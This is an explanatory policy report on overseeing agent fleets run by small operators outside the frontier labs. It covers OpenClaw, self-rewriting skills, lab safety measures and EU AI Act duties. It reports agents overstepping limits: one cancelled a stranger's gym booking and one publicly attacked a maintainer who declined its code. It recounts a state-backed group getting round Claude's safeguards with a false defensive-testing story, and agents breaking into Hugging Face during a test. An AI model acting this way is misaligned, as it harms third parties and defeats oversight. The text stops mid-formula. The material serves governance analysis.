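# Who oversees fleets of AI agents run outside the frontier labs

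## What an agent fleet is and who runs one

An AI agent is a language model placed in software that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps with little human input. The model itself only produces text. The surrounding software, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions, such as sending an email or running a program, and passes the results back to the model, which then produces the next step. The harness also gives the model its memory, schedule and permissions. An agent fleet is many agents run at the same time by or for one operator, whether or not the agents communicate with each other. The operator is the person or organisation that sets up and runs the agents. EU law uses the term "deployer" for a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, but the term excludes personal, non-professional use and so leaves out many hobbyists.

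Frontier labs are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train models at or near the highest current capability. Most AI safety practice and most new AI law concern them. A small operator is any operator that is not a frontier lab and falls below the size thresholds of frontier AI laws. It can now run dozens or hundreds of agents without training a model, and people who work on AI policy disagree about who, if anyone, should oversee those agents.

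The line between an agent and an ordinary program is not sharp. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024), a workshop report from Georgetown University, proposes four properties that a system can have to a greater or lesser degree. A more agentic system pursues longer and more complex goals, works in less predictable surroundings, makes and revises its own plan, and acts directly instead of only advising. A chatbot that suggests tactics to a human hacker scores low on direct action, because the hacker decides what to run. A system that plans and carries out a whole intrusion from one general instruction scores high on all four.

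The same report calls the harness by an older word, "scaffolding", and describes it as usually simple software. Operators make most of their own choices in the harness, so two operators who use the same model can end up with agents that do very different things. Harrison Chase, who runs the tooling company LangChain, uses the phrase "harness engineering" for building the guardrails, tools and connections around a model so that it behaves correctly in a given line of work, according to Computer Weekly's *Why OpenClaw agents are the next big enterprise challenge* (2026).

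### How OpenClaw turns a model into a fleet

OpenClaw is a free, open-source harness that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer or on a rented server, takes instructions through messaging services such as Telegram and Discord, and can run commands and read and write files. Other harnesses do much the same, but OpenClaw has unusually thorough public documentation, and many hobbyists and small firms have adopted it.

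One running copy of OpenClaw can hold many agents. According to OpenClaw's *Multi-Agent Routing*, a central process called the Gateway keeps the agents separate, each with its own folder of instructions and notes, logins and conversation history, and sends incoming messages to the right agent. Adding an agent mostly means adding a folder, some settings and a routing rule. All the agents can share one model. An agent can also start subagents for part of a job, so a fleet may grow without the operator adding anything.

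A schedule lets the agents run unprompted. OpenClaw's *Quick decision guide* describes a "heartbeat", a turn that the software starts every 30 minutes by default to let the agent check whether anything needs attention. The operator can add jobs that run at fixed times or when an outside service sends a signal. Standing orders, which are instructions stored in the agent's files, are loaded into every session and give the agent permanent authority over a defined area of work. An agent with a standing order to chase unpaid invoices and a job that wakes it each morning will keep chasing them until someone turns it off.

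A skill gives an agent a packaged procedure for a repeatable task, written mainly in plain language, sometimes with scripts and templates. By February 2026 the project's public repository, ClawHub, held thousands of user-contributed skills that had received minimal vetting, according to a legal explainer on Mondaq (2026). A single command installs a skill. One ClawHub skill, *Skill Engineer*, produces other skills, using separate subagents to design, review and test them.

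Finally, the agents need credentials, such as passwords, tokens and API keys (strings that identify an account to an online service), to get into a mailbox or a customer database. According to OpenClaw's skill-writing guide, the operator attaches a key to a skill in a settings file, and the software makes the key available only during the agent's turn. A request with a valid key looks to the online service like a request from the account's owner.

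Nobody has a reliable count of OpenClaw's users. The most concrete figure comes from Tencent Cloud, which had passed 100,000 OpenClaw users on its low-cost servers by early March 2026, according to China Innovation Watch's *OpenClaw's China frenzy* (2026). Four other Chinese cloud companies had also begun to offer one-click installation. By then, 247,000 accounts had starred the project on GitHub, where developers share code, though a star is a bookmark and shows interest more than use. Moltbook, a social network on which only agents may post, had 37,000 registered agents within days of its launch in late January, according to Mondaq.

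A much larger number appears in ClawBeat's *Peter Steinberger Almost Deleted OpenClaw. Then 4.7 Million People Downloaded It* (2026), a summary of another newsletter's article. The text under that headline reports 4.7 million downloads in a single week, not 4.7 million people. Downloads can include updates and automated installations, so the figure is better treated as a sign of growth than as a count of users. None of these numbers separates a person with one agent from a firm with three hundred, so they don't show how many fleets exist.

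### Where the model comes from

A harness does nothing until the operator connects it to a model. The operator can obtain a model in three ways, which differ in who else can see the agents' work and who can stop it.

Many operators use a frontier lab's hosted service. The model runs on the lab's computers, or on those of a cloud company that sells it for the lab, and the operator reaches it through a subscription or an API key. Setup in OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, starts with whatever the user's computer already has, including a ChatGPT or Claude subscription. The lab can also change its terms. In March 2026 Anthropic limited the use of Claude subscriptions in open agent platforms, and Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026) gave instructions in response for moving the affected agents to other models. Hugging Face distributes such models and had a commercial interest in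 the move, but its instructions show how little work switching suppliers can take.

Hugging Face called an open-weight model on a third party's servers the fastest alternative. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model's weights, which are the numerical parameters that training produces. Many companies run these models and sell access to them. OpenClaw's documentation lists several such hosts as model sources, alongside the labs' own services and intermediaries such as OpenRouter that pass requests on to many suppliers. For the operator, using a host feels much like using a lab. But the company that trained the model need not handle the requests, and if one host refuses a customer, another may offer the same weights.

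An operator can also download the weights and run the model on its own machines. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* matches models to hardware for OpenClaw users: a 35-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen for the DGX Spark (a small desktop machine for AI work), a 27-billion-parameter version for graphics cards with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, and models with 9 to 12 billion parameters for cheaper cards. These models are small compared with frontier models. Hugging Face recommends running models locally for privacy, "full control" and the lack of usage charges. Running them locally also means that no outside company sees what the agents ask the model to do.

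One fleet can combine all three routes. Computer Weekly reported that Aravind Srinivas, who heads the AI search company Perplexity, told a panel in March 2026 that businesses will probably use proprietary models for hard reasoning and open ones for formatting, routing and tool use. Hermes Agent, another harness, already supports such a mix. Nous Research's *LLM and Model Providers* describes its settings for using hosted services and self-run models together, routing requests between them, and switching to a second supplier when the first fails. A lab that serves such a fleet sees only the requests sent to it.

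### What an agent can change about itself

Self-modification means an agent changing its own memory, instructions, tools, code or weights. The most common form is note-taking.

OpenClaw stores an agent's memory in plain text files. According to its *Memory overview*, the agent writes daily notes, a file of long-term facts and decisions, and a profile of its user. The software loads the long-term file and the profile at the start of a session. A background process called "dreaming", on by default, scores recent notes and adds those that pass its thresholds to the long-term file, excluding material from sources the software has marked as untrusted. An agent might, for example, record that its owner wants to approve every payment above 100 euros, and find the note the next morning. But the note is only a reminder. According to the documentation, memory does not enforce policy, and operators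 who want a hard limit should use approval settings and sandboxing (confining the agent to a closed-off part of the computer).

Instructions and skills affect an agent's conduct more directly, because they set out how it does a job. Suppose an agent follows a saved procedure for putting a new version of a website on a test server, and the step for reversing a failed release is wrong. If the agent rewrites the step, every later run uses the new text. In June 2026 the developers at OpenClaw argued that a person should see such a change before it takes effect, because a bad skill can affect every later task, whereas a bad answer affects only one. Later releases reversed the default. In the version that OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop* describes, a background run reviews the conversation after about every ten steps of model work and saves what it finds useful, and the change takes effect immediately.

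The software still has some safeguards. It keeps the earlier version of a skill so that the operator can undo a change, rejects a skill if its security scanner finds a critical fault, and withholds the skill-writing tool from sandboxed agents. Operators can also choose a mode in which background reviews only produce drafts. But skills that an agent writes for itself bypass the operator's lists restricting which skills it may use. Operators must therefore now ask for review, and many people never change a default.

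Code is the harness and the programs that extend it. OpenClaw reported in August that its team uses its own agents to build OpenClaw, so agents help write the software that later agents run on. People take part in that work and publish the releases. Because the source is open, a private operator doesn't need people to do either. An agent with permission to edit files and run commands could repair a faulty add-on in its own installation or remove a check that slows it down.

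Changing a model's weights requires a training run, which takes data, computing power and access to the parameters. On the panel that Computer Weekly covered, Daniel Nadler of the healthcare company OpenEvidence said that a hospital's agent for disputing denied insurance claims should be trained in claims procedure. He said this training has to start from an open model. In his example, people would do the retraining. It would be self-modification if the agent collected the records of its own past claims and started the training run itself. An agent on a hosted model can rewrite its notes, its skills and parts of its harness without changing the model's weights.

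### Who the small operators are

Hobbyists are the most visible group. Nearly 1,000 people came to an installation event outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen in March 2026, and China Innovation Watch found a retired aviation engineer and a nine-year-old in the queue. Hobbyists' projects are mostly domestic, but they can still affect strangers. Willison (2026), in *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, quotes an agent whose user was fourth on a waiting list at an Australian gym. The agent found that the booking site did not check who was cancelling a reservation, tried cancelling the place of the first person on the list, and reported that its user had moved up to third.

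Start-ups use agents in place of staff. *'Tek kişilik şirket'lerin yükselişi... Arkasında yapay zeka var*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, describes a wave of one-person companies in China. One founder, Wang Xiaoyan, set up a business with OpenClaw and values having an assistant that can work around the clock. A consultant in the same article says such companies automate marketing, finance and administration. Established businesses will mostly use agents for existing chores. Linux Journal's *OpenClaw in 2026* (2026) gives sending emails and updating customer records as typical tasks.

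Criminal groups can assemble a fleet from the same parts. In October 2024, Toner and colleagues forecast that agents would make misuse by scammers and cybercriminals easier, but they were not reporting actual cases. Unlike other operators, criminals will not register, answer letters or keep honest records, which matters for any scheme of oversight.

Some people release agents and then stop supervising them. In February 2026 an account that appeared to run on OpenClaw proposed a code change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library that volunteers maintain. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, declined it, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written that accused him of prejudice. Willison (2026), in *4 posts tagged “openclaw”*, judged the agent autonomous enough to have done this by itself. It is unclear whether its operator was watching. Either way, Shambaugh could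 not easily tell from the account whom to complain to. The extreme case would be a self-sovereign agent, which pays its own running costs, can move between hosts and needs no human to keep it going.

Pellworth, an invented firm, combines several of these features. It has ten employees and runs 400 agents. Some of the agents find customers, write to them and agree prices, while the rest trade on financial markets with the firm's money. Pellworth downloaded an open-weight model, trained it further on its own sales letters and trading records, and did not test whether the developer's built-in refusals survived. The altered model runs on the firm's own machines, so no lab or model host sees the work, although the agents still need email accounts, a broker and a bank. The agents rewrite their own skills, and the changes take effect without approval. The employees mean no harm, but they don't read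 the changes. If each agent changed one skill a day, there would be forty changes a day for each employee to read.

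## What the labs do for safety, and where each measure stops

A lab-level measure is a safety measure that a developer applies to its own model, service or customers. Each one depends on something the lab owns or can see. A lab can train only a model whose weights it holds, read only the requests that reach its computers, and close only the accounts it opened. Pellworth runs an altered model on its own machines, so no lab can retrain that model, read its requests or cut off its access. Many other operators rent their models from a lab, and lab-level measures have caught some of them.

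### Safety training

After its main training run, a model will continue almost any text, including a phishing email. The lab then trains it further, on examples and graded answers, until it tends to help with ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. OpenAI describes the behaviour it is aiming for in a public document called the Model Spec. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation, and said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version. An operator who reads the Model Spec therefore learns how OpenAI wants its models to behave, which may differ from how its current models behave.

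Safety training changes a model's weights and its effect stays in them, so it is the only lab-level measure that a user downloads along with the model. An agent on somebody's desktop may refuse to write a threatening letter because of training the developer did a year earlier, and nobody at the developer will know of the request. But anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Even without access to the weights, someone can train a second model on a lab model's outputs, and that model can learn the skills without the safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*.

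A customer of a hosted service doesn't hold the weights, but whether the model refuses still depends on what the customer tells it. Checking whether a set of passwords works is routine for a company's security staff and a crime for an intruder, and both may ask in the same words. The model usually cannot independently verify who is asking.

### Tests before release

Before a lab releases a model, it tests what the model can do and compares the results with thresholds it set in advance. If the model crosses a threshold, the lab is supposed to add stronger safeguards. The labs write these rules themselves. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, is voluntary and covers catastrophic risks. Anthropic's examples of these risks are existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems.

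Anthropic's lowest weapons threshold covers models that could significantly help people with limited expertise, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon. A higher one covers models that could help well-funded expert teams. Anthropic also has thresholds for AI systems in a position to carry out sabotage and for automating research. It would treat the research threshold as crossed if, for instance, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic admits that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

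The policy became less absolute with version 3.0 in February 2026. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Since then, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic will not commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic now also publishes Risk Reports on its models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment, welcomed the extra transparency but noted that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

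Even Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations are addressed to developers. For the lowest weapons threshold, Anthropic wants a frontier developer to argue convincingly that its products or stolen weights will not make individuals and small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe. A firm that lawfully downloads another company's published model uses neither. Anthropic would like outside bodies to decide which developers must make such arguments, and adds in a footnote that these bodies should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary work.

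OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets two main capability levels. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. An internal advisory group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, but management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. In September 2026 OpenAI rated a model, Astra, Critical for the first time. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

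The 2025 framework lists autonomous replication, the ability closest to that of a self-sovereign agent, only as a "Research Category", meaning an area that could pose severe risks but did not yet meet the criteria for full tracking. That may change. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August the company was rewriting the framework after its own agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives that incident and the early evidence about Astra as the company's reasons for strengthening safeguards throughout training.

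Tests protect outsiders only if the lab can act on the results. A lab that runs its own model can delay, restrict or withdraw it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and again before release to customers, and cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company held back. A developer that publishes a model's weights decides on release only once, because it cannot recall the copies if someone later discovers a dangerous ability.

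The results also lose their value when somebody changes the model. The developer of Pellworth's model may have tested it thoroughly, but it did so before Pellworth trained the model on its trading records. Pellworth's likely harms are also too small for these thresholds. If its 400 agents sent misleading offers to every small shop in a country, the shops would lose money, but the fleet would not come near a threshold set for weapons of mass destruction.

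### The White House accord

Six companies have promised to let outsiders check their controls. On 29 September 2026 executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

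- technical controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend) and keep it from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. It does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe one testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so two signatories could pass very different audits. The companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards.

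In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the task, they can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

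This allows closer inspection than reading a lab's own reports, but it covers only what belongs to the lab. Alibaba, whose Qwen models NVIDIA recommends to OpenClaw users, did not sign the accord. NVIDIA did, but the accord's four layers concern companies that train and deploy frontier models, and someone who buys an NVIDIA graphics card to run Qwen at home has made no commitments under it.

### Classifiers and monitoring on hosted services

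A classifier here is an AI model that reads the traffic between a customer and the main model and scores it for signs of misuse. The most detailed account of how the parts fit together is an October 2024 plan that Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page. One set of classifiers would score the customer's prompt and the model's answer in real time, updating the score every few letters so the service could step in before the answer was complete.

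Slower checks would follow. A cheap model would scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger model for closer study. If someone discovered a jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards, Anthropic would retrain the classifiers to catch it. If it could not do so at once, it would adjust the main model's instructions. People would take over the difficult cases.

Under its current policy, Anthropic commits to using classifiers at least as robust as its first generation, but warns that it cannot guarantee results against attackers who keep adapting. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has widened its monitoring to cover its frontier models in most settings, both inside the company and among customers. It monitors the models' reasoning as well as their actions. It also tests how readable that reasoning is, because a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier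 to catch than one that leaves it out.

All this requires the traffic to pass through the lab. If another company hosts an open-weight model, the host can install its own classifiers, but the developer will not see the prompts or the answers. If the operator runs the model on its own machines, only the operator can monitor it. Pellworth could store every message its agents write and have a second model read them, but its employees don't read the changes to the agents' skills, and they would first have to decide that the monitoring was worth the effort.

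### Customer checks, restricted access and bans

A lab can decide whom it serves and on what terms. In the 2024 plan, Anthropic reserved its closest vetting for partners who needed the standard safeguards adjusted, for example to do safety testing. It would examine whether the partner was trustworthy and the work beneficial. General users would get the standard safeguards. An operator that wanted a few hundred ordinary sales agents would have had no reason to go through this vetting.

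A lab can also protect its strongest models more heavily than its cheaper ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but none of its Fable or Mythos models apart from one case of illicit distillation. It says safeguards greatly reduce Mythos's ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. This is encouraging, although the report can cover only misuse that Anthropic noticed.

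When a customer breaks the rules, the lab can close the account. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, about sixteen a week, after its automated safeguards or investigators identified them. One person can open several accounts, so the number of people banned may be lower, and nobody knows how many offenders went unnoticed.

A ban or a background check also helps only if the person using the account owns it. Anthropic reports that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, stole AI API keys from their victims and used one for about three weeks against other organisations, including a French retail chain. Vetting the key's rightful owner would not have revealed the thieves. A banned operator can also move to another supplier, and an operator with downloaded weights has no account to ban.

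### Incident response and the GTG-1002 case

A lab that finds misuse can close the accounts involved, warn the victims, inform the authorities and other companies, and adjust its classifiers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes such a response in unusual detail. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using its model, Claude, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it. The company confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

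GTG-1002 ran a fleet of agents. Its software divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to groups of agents in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming work. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were doing defensive tests, and each job looked harmless in isolation. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and giving approval.

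Anthropic eventually detected the attack because it went on for so long. It could see thousands of requests at the peak, with several operations per second sustained over time, a rate no person could keep up by hand. Far more data was also going into Claude than text was coming out, a sign that the agents were sorting through stolen files. Over the next ten days Anthropic worked out the extent of the attack, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified victims and authorities. It later improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began working on ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

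Anthropic could see only the use of Claude. The operators used their own software to track each attack, move it from one phase to the next and combine the results. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, but it based this on the timing, volume and pattern of activity, which would make work that people did without Claude hard to count. The group also seems to have given other teams its access to some of the victims' systems. Anthropic does not report what those teams did, or whether the group carried on with another model.

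The bans therefore interrupted the campaign without disabling the fleet's other parts. GTG-1002 relied mostly on freely available hacking tools, and a ban would not stop an operator from connecting the same tools to a different model. GTG-1002 had a state's backing, but by September 2026 Anthropic had found the same way of working among every class of attacker it investigated, down to lone individuals. Anyone can now download a framework such as PentAGI that reproduces much of it, so a small operator can build something similar without a state's support.

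### The measures against the three routes

The table shows what remains of each measure under each of the three ways to obtain a model. For open-weight models, "developer" means the company that trained and published the model, whether or not it is a frontier lab.

| Measure | What it depends on | Lab's hosted model | Open-weight model on a third party's servers | Open-weight model on the operator's machines |
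|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Control of the weights | Works, though a false story can get round it | Works if nobody has altered the weights | Works until the operator alters the weights |
| Tests and thresholds | Control of the release | The lab can delay, restrict or withdraw the model | The developer can decide only before publication | The same, and the results may not fit an altered model |
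| Classifiers and monitoring | Sight of the traffic | The lab can read and block requests | The host can, if it chooses to | Only the operator can |
| Customer checks and bans | An account in the right person's name | The lab can refuse or remove a customer | The host can, but another host may accept the customer | No account exists |
| Incident response | Detection, and a way to act | The lab can ban, warn and repair | The host can act; the developer can improve only later versions | The operator or a victim has to notice |

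Pellworth belongs in the last column. The only measures applied to its model were the developer's safety training and release tests, and Pellworth's extra training has made the effect of both uncertain. If one of its agents starts promising customers discounts that the firm won't honour, no lab will see the messages or be able to switch the agent off.

Moving to a lab's hosted model would change this, but perhaps less than one might hope. The lab could read the sales letters and close the account. Anthropic investigates scams and fraud, among other harms, so it might notice an outright swindle. It probably would not notice a pushy letter or a foolish trade with the firm's own money, because the requests would look like ordinary business.

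OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require model hosts, application providers and users, as well as frontier developers, to secure the systems they control. OpenAI has an interest in sharing the burden, but its proposal matches the gaps shown in the table.

### What a lab misses on its own service

Even when an operator sends every request to one lab, the lab sees much of the harness but not all of it. Each request carries text the harness has put together, such as the agent's instructions, some of its notes and the result of its last action. Anthropic learned a lot this way about GTG-20006, an espionage operation it links to Russia. According to Anthropic, the agents rebuilt the group's malware whenever a security product detected it, and the person in charge stepped in mainly to edit the Claude Code skills that drove the work.

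But a request does not show what will happen to the model's answer. Suppose Pellworth has moved its sales agents to a hosted model, and one of them asks for an offer letter with a price of 900 euros. The lab can read the letter but cannot tell whether an employee will check it or whether the harness will send it to 5,000 shops within the minute. If the agent rewrote its own rule on discounts the night before, the lab may see the new rule but not whether anyone approved it. The lab could ask Pellworth, but would have to trust the reply.

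A fleet can also divide its work among several suppliers, as Hermes Agent allows. This makes patterns harder to spot, though it is not a sign of bad intent. If each of Pellworth's 400 agents sent one request a minute, the fleet would send nearly seven a second. If the requests were split evenly among four suppliers, each would receive fewer than two a second. One supplier might see the agents choosing customers and another might see the letters, but neither could connect the two.

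Labs can partly make up for this by sharing what they find. Anthropic notified industry partners about GTG-1002, but only after it had recognised the operation from its own traffic. Labs may have nothing to share if no single lab sees enough to become suspicious.

Release tests also have a gap, though the argument for it rests on how the tests work, not on an experiment. A lab tests one model with a given set of instructions and tools, but a fleet may combine several models, and its notes and skills may be different next week. For example, one Pellworth agent might note that customers reply faster when an offer expires the same day. A second agent might turn the note into a skill, and a third might then begin to invent deadlines. The lab may have checked that its model refuses a direct order to deceive customers, but nobody gave such an order here, and the note did not exist when the lab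 ran its tests.

The labs sometimes test agents in groups. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet from its training systems or contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. The company learns from this whether its own containment works. To run a comparable test on Pellworth's fleet, a lab would need the agents' current skills, notes and permissions, and would have to collect them again whenever they changed.

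## What AI laws require of a small operator today

Some AI laws and official frameworks apply before anything goes wrong, unlike liability laws such as California's AB 316, which matter only after someone is harmed. To see how far they reach, suppose Pellworth has its office in the EU and also sells to shops in the United States, Singapore and China.

### When the EU AI Act covers an agent

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and has no separate category for agents. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as content or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says an agent will typically meet this definition because it combines a general-purpose model with some kind of interface, though the Commission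 calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) also concludes that most agents are AI systems under the Act.

The Act assigns duties by role, and one firm can be both a provider and a deployer. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Pellworth combined an altered model with a harness and used the result in its own business, so it is probably the provider of its sales system as well as the deployer. If it had rented a finished sales agent from a software company, it would be only a deployer.

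Pellworth would still fall under the Act if it moved its office abroad, as long as people in the EU received its agents' letters. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* explains that the rules can apply to a company anywhere if its system's output is used in the EU. Private use is exempt, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, so the hobbyist whose agent tried to cancel a stranger's place on a gym waiting list would have had no duties as a deployer even in Europe.

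### Why most agents are not high-risk

Most of the Act's demanding duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are regulated products that need an outside safety assessment, or because they help keep such products safe. Others are high-risk because their provider intends them for a use listed in Annex III. The annex has eight areas, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review.

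The list does not include writing sales letters, trading with a firm's own money, or most of the chores that small operators give to agents, such as answering email or updating customer records. The power of the model makes no difference. In an example from AAIF, an agent that summarises internal documents may carry few legal duties, but the same agent may become high-risk once someone connects it to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants.

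Agents sold for any purpose are harder to classify. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), proposed in May, a system would count as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost everything and does not consistently exclude the high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promotes those uses. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as, in effect, a presumption that broadly marketed multi-purpose systems are high-risk.

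If the final version keeps this rule, many all-purpose office agents and the companies that sell them could fall into the strictest category. Pellworth should be able to stay out by documenting that its agents only sell and trade, as long as that remains true. The guidelines are not binding, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

A firm running a fleet could have one agent collect job applications, a second score them and a third write the rejections, then argue that no single agent had made a hiring decision. According to Freshfields, the draft also requires such an arrangement to be assessed as a whole, including when it consists of agents. Arthur Cox notes that putting a person at the end of the chain does not change the classification either, because the system's purpose stays the same.

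Pellworth's fleet could still become high-risk without anyone at the firm deciding that it should. Some of the shops it sells to probably belong to sole traders, whose credit records are those of private individuals. Suppose some customers pay late, and an agent writes itself a skill for judging a shopkeeper's creditworthiness before offering thirty days to pay. Annex III covers that use. Under Article 25 of the Act, whoever changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on a provider's duties, but the article was written for changes that people decide to make. Pellworth would probably be responsible, since the system is its own, but it wouldn't know that its duties had changed.

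Experts also struggle to apply the categories. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which specialists could not conclusively classify nearly 40 percent of 106 uses of AI.

### The delay to December 2027 and August 2028

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to delay them, citing late technical standards and slow preparations in the member states. It moved the duties for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

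Most systems already in use on the new dates will come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This rule is workable for a product that changes once a year, but Pellworth's agents may make 400 small changes a day, and somebody would have to decide when these add up to a significant one.

If Pellworth ran a high-risk system in 2028, its duties as a provider would include managing risks continuously, documenting the system, and designing it so that people could understand, override and stop it. The Omnibus lets small firms use a simplified form for the documentation, but they must still meet the underlying requirements.

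A firm that only deploys somebody else's high-risk agent would have much less to do. It must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor how the system performs, and suspend it if a serious risk appears. Gardhouse and colleagues find a gap between the provider's duties and the deployer's. The provider must build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer, but the Act does not clearly oblige the deployer to put the specified measures in place, even though the deployer is the party closest to what the agent does.

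### What Pellworth owes now

Three sets of duties apply to Pellworth's sales agents whether or not they are high-risk. One requires providers and deployers to take measures to support "AI literacy" among their staff, meaning the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. Before July 2026 they had to ensure a sufficient level of it, but the European Union softened the duty after businesses complained of the burden. Under the new text, no firm has to guarantee any particular level for any individual. A short course for Pellworth's ten employees might well satisfy the duty.

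The Act also prohibits a few practices, including manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Pellworth's agents might come close to violating this ban if they invented deadlines to hurry customers. A false deadline is deceptive, but a shopkeeper who spends 900 euros one week too early has probably not suffered significant harm in the Act's sense. There would be a much stronger case against an agent that identified shopkeepers in financial distress and pressed them into ruinous contracts.

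The third set of duties concerns openness and has applied since 2 August 2026. If an agent deals directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. So when a Pellworth agent haggles with a shopkeeper by email, the shopkeeper should be told that it is AI. Providers of systems that generate text must also mark the output in a form that software can detect. For systems that were on the market before August, the Omnibus gives providers until 2 December 2026 to start marking output.

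These duties have little to do with controlling a fleet. Pellworth does not have to test whether its altered model still refuses harmful requests, read the changes to its agents' skills, keep a record of what they do, or be able to stop them all at once. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists data protection, cybersecurity and product liability rules among the other EU rules that providers of agents have to follow. Pellworth's lists of shopkeepers contain personal data, for instance, so data protection law limits what the agents may do with them.

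A national market surveillance authority, the kind of body that also checks the safety of ordinary products, would enforce the law. Its powers include unannounced inspections and, under certain conditions, access to source code. But Pellworth does not have to register a system that is not high-risk, so the authority would probably learn of the fleet only if someone complained.

### When altering a model makes someone its provider

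The Act sets separate duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Pellworth trained such a model further, so it may have become a model provider too.

The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The model's provider must document it, give information to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the EU AI Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also assess and reduce dangers such as loss of control.

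Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) and its *General FAQ*, someone who alters a model becomes a provider if the alteration uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If the original model's computing power is unknown and can't be estimated, the threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for one with systemic risk, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*.

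A rough calculation shows how far Pellworth is from the threshold. A common estimate for the computing power used in training is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

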